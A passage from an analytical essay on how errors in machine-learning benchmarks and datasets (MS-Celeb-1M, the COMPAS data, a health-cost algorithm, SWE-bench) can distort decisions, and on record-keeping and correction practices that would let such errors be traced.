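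The creators did not make clear why the datasets had been withdrawn. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M because "the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised publicly, but not through the dataset's official channels, and the dataset's web address stopped working. A researcher who already had a copy could easily have missed the news or taken the dead link for a technical problem.

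Peng and colleagues set out to trace the datasets through the literature, and even they found it difficult. None of the 38 datasets in one part of the study had a permanent identifier, and only six of 60 sampled papers gave a web address or similar information about where to get the data. In 42 of 446 cases, the team couldn't determine which dataset had been used, and about 50 more cases were hard to settle.

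A later count suggests that use of MS-Celeb-1M eventually fell. Peng and colleagues found 21 code repositories with models trained on it, while *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four projects still using it in December 2022. But the two teams searched differently. The later team found no relevant projects through the code-sharing site's own search and used Google instead, so it may have missed some.

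The third dataset, Labeled Faces in the Wild, shows how a benchmark's role can change without its creators' involvement. Its creators released it in 2007 for research on recognising faces in ordinary photographs. As systems improved, companies began to advertise their scores, and Peng and colleagues identified four commercial systems promoted this way. In 2019, 12 years after the release, the creators warned against using the benchmark to conclude that a system is suitable for any commercial purpose.

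These cases are only a rough guide to what happens when a benchmark's answer key is wrong. The critics' main objection to MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC was ethical, and a researcher could ignore it and still get usable results. Researchers have a stronger selfish reason to abandon a benchmark that gives wrong results. But they may keep using the old version to compare their numbers with earlier papers.

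Some recent cases do concern measurement. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* notes that RealToxicityPrompts, a test of how often models produce offensive text, could no longer distinguish several versions of GPT by 2023 but was still widely used after 2024. SWE-bench Verified also stayed in use after OpenAI published the case against it.

### An error in data that hundreds of arguments relied on

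*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) examines a plain mistake in a dataset that became perhaps the most widely used in research on algorithmic fairness. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published the dataset, which contains records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, along with an analysis that called the scores biased against Black people.

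ProPublica wanted to know who had reoffended within two years of receiving a COMPAS score. Its data on later arrests ended around April 1, 2016, so the two-year dataset should have included only people scored by April 1, 2014. ProPublica applied this cutoff only to people who had not reoffended. As a result, the dataset wrongly included 998 reoffenders who were scored after the cutoff.

The mistake raised the share of people who reoffended within two years from 36.2% to 45.1%, which distorted any figure that depends on that share. Suppose a tool flags 60% of the people who reoffend and 30% of those who don't. With a reoffending rate of 45.1%, about 62% of the flagged people reoffend. With a rate of 36.2%, about 53% do, even though the tool is just as good at telling the two groups apart.

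Adding reoffenders can't affect the false positive rate, which is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool wrongly flags. Barenstein also found little change in the false negative rate or in overall accuracy. ProPublica's accusation of bias relied heavily on differences in false positive rates between Black and white defendants, so the mistake doesn't refute that part of its case.

Barenstein believed he was the first to point out the mistake, three years after ProPublica published the data. One earlier team had rebuilt its dataset from ProPublica's original database and may have avoided the problem without identifying it. Finding out which published conclusions were wrong would require checking which version of the data and which statistics each paper used. A paper about false positive rates might need no correction, while one that used the same file to estimate how often flagged people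 reoffend could be substantially wrong.

The published reoffending rate alone would not have revealed the error, but Barenstein could find and measure it because ProPublica had also published individual records with the date of each COMPAS score. A graph of those dates showed that people who had not reoffended stopped appearing in the data after April 1, 2014, while reoffenders continued to appear until the end of the year.

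### A decision whose effects researchers could calculate

American health systems use software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex medical needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product, which predicted how much a patient's care would cost. Hospitals treated the prediction as a measure of how much help the patient needed.

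The score predicted cost accurately, and Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same medical expenses. But Black patients' expenses averaged $1,801 less per year than those of equally ill white patients, in part because Black patients faced more barriers to getting care. The score was therefore a poor measure of health. At the score where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

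Obermeyer and colleagues could work out what this meant for the selection of patients because the hospital had a fixed rule: it identified everyone above the 97th percentile for the programme. They simulated a fairer selection in these steps:

1. Take the white patient who is only just above the cutoff and the Black patient who is only just below it.
2. If the Black patient has more chronic conditions, swap the two.
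3. Repeat until the patients at the cutoff are equally ill.

In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is a direct estimate of how using cost as a stand-in for health changed who qualified for help. It covers only automatic selection, although doctors also considered patients above the 55th percentile. The simulation also doesn't estimate how many people became sicker because they missed out.

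The table compares the information available in this case with the two decisions described earlier.

| | Scores | Rule for the decision | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital programme | Recorded for every patient | Everyone above the 97th percentile | Diagnoses, laboratory results and costs for people on both sides of the cutoff |
| Safeguards for Claude Opus 4 | Results of several tests, plus testers' reports | A judgment that the need for safeguards couldn't be ruled out | No record of the same release without them |
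| Invented purchase of model A | Two totals | Buy the model with the higher one | Results for A only |

The hospital also made thousands of similar decisions by the same rule, so the researchers could compare patients with each other. A company that releases one model or signs one contract has no such set of decisions to compare, even if it keeps careful records. The researchers also point out that outsiders normally can't study commercial algorithms like this one in as much detail as they did.

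### Would people have decided differently?

Many decisions would probably have been the same with accurate scores. Anthropic had planned its safeguards before it knew how well Opus 4 would do. A buyer who only needs to know which model is better is also fairly safe if the benchmark's flaws affect all models alike, as the stable rankings on ImageNet suggest.

A large lead offers some protection even when flaws affect models differently. In the invented purchase, the 219 broken items could not have reversed a lead of 220 or more, or about 30 percentage points. Smaller leads can be quite safe too. If A had led by 100 items overall, B could be the better model only if A had passed at least 101 more of the broken items than B, which is unlikely unless A had copied or memorised the answers. But companies often choose between models that are only a few points apart, and a modest difference on the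 broken items is then enough to put the worse model ahead.

The same reasoning applies to safety thresholds. If a benchmark's errors never move a score by more than five points and a rule takes effect at 50%, errors could change the outcome only for models that score between 45% and 55%. The European code also requires a safety margin that allows for errors in the evaluation. With a ten-point margin, a company that considers a score of 60% dangerous would act at 50%, so it would still act in time if the benchmark scored the model up to ten points too low.

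A precautionary rule protects mainly against one kind of error. If tests overstate a model's abilities, the company adds safeguards it doesn't need. These take computing power and sometimes block legitimate requests. Anthropic said it might remove them if further evaluation showed they were unnecessary. If tests understate the abilities, a dangerous model may get no extra protection. In a later trial, AI models gave novices no clear advantage in completing core laboratory tasks, but this result doesn't show which error is more likely for today's models.

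Benchmark errors are most likely to change decisions about models near a threshold. These models are also the hardest to assess. Anthropic observed that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches the level of concern. A company most needs an accurate test for these models, and it has the least other evidence about them.

The argument that most decisions would have been the same is therefore a good reason not to assume widespread harm. It is weaker when the competing models were close, and it doesn't apply to people who need the score itself to be accurate. The buyer in the invented example would have been misled about A's abilities even if A had been the better choice, and might have hired too few programmers to handle the tasks A failed.

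### Records that would make tracing possible

Item-level results would do the most to reveal reversals like the one in the hypothetical purchase. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that researchers should publish them alongside total scores whenever the law and ethics allow. Its proposed format stores the original item with the exact input the model received, the settings and each answer. Anyone could then remove the broken items and recalculate the scores without running the models again.

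The main objections are the work involved and the risk that published questions will end up in training data. To allow simple recalculations, an evaluator could publish only an ID for each item and whether the model passed it, while keeping the question and answer secret. This would have let the buyer discover that B was better as soon as the auditors published the IDs of the broken items. Outsiders still couldn't look for new errors, since they couldn't read the items.

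Recalculation works well for items an audit removes, but less well for items it repairs. The makers of SWE-bench Pro removed 89 items, repaired 391, and left 251 unchanged, so old results for those 251 remain usable. For many of the 228 items where the main fault was in the grading setup, evaluators may be able to regrade the code if they saved it. But if the repair changed the task description, the model has to attempt the task again, which may be impossible if the developer has withdrawn the model.

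Version numbers are the easiest remedy. Epoch AI's new version of FrontierMath has one, along with a dated list of changes. A useful record would also include the number of items and the settings, because two people can run the same version differently. Peng and colleagues recommend storing datasets in standard repositories, where they can have permanent identifiers and documentation. Researchers can use an identifier to search for papers that used a flawed version, but they won't find private uses this way, such as a company's choice of supplier.

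For those, someone inside the organisation has to record the decision. The European code asks for more than most buyers are likely to write down. Companies that sign it must explain why they consider a model's risks acceptable, how they reached that decision, and what foreseeable conditions would make their explanation no longer hold. They must also keep track of their key decisions, and keep documentation on the model's evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after release.

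The most valuable entry would be a note, written before people see the results, of what score would change their minds. The company in the invented example could have written that it would choose the cheaper model, B, unless A led by at least three points on the current version of the benchmark. After the audit, anyone with the corrected scores could then see that it should have bought B. Without such a note, the company can only guess how much the four-point lead affected its choice.

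Such records have drawbacks. A developer that commits to a precise threshold has a reason to keep scores just below it, and a written admission that a decision depended on one weak test could be used against the developer in court. Giving regulators confidential access would reduce that legal risk. But the code's drafters expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 developers, so it will produce no records of most purchases.

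Correction notices are useful only if they reach the people who have copies. A notice on DukeMTMC's original page would have reached very few of the researchers who used the data in 2020, since nearly all of them used derived versions. Peng and colleagues recommend that creators state clearly when and why they withdraw a dataset, and try to have the notice displayed wherever copies or derived versions remain available. Conference organisers could also require authors to check whether their data have been withdrawn.

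Notices also create more work for the people who maintain datasets, and dataset creators told Peng and colleagues that their field already undervalues their work. Corrections can also be wrong. OpenAI's two reviews of SWE-bench Pro, for example, disagreed about how many items were broken. A notice should therefore list the affected items and the evidence against each one, so that users who disagree with some verdicts can recalculate the scores.
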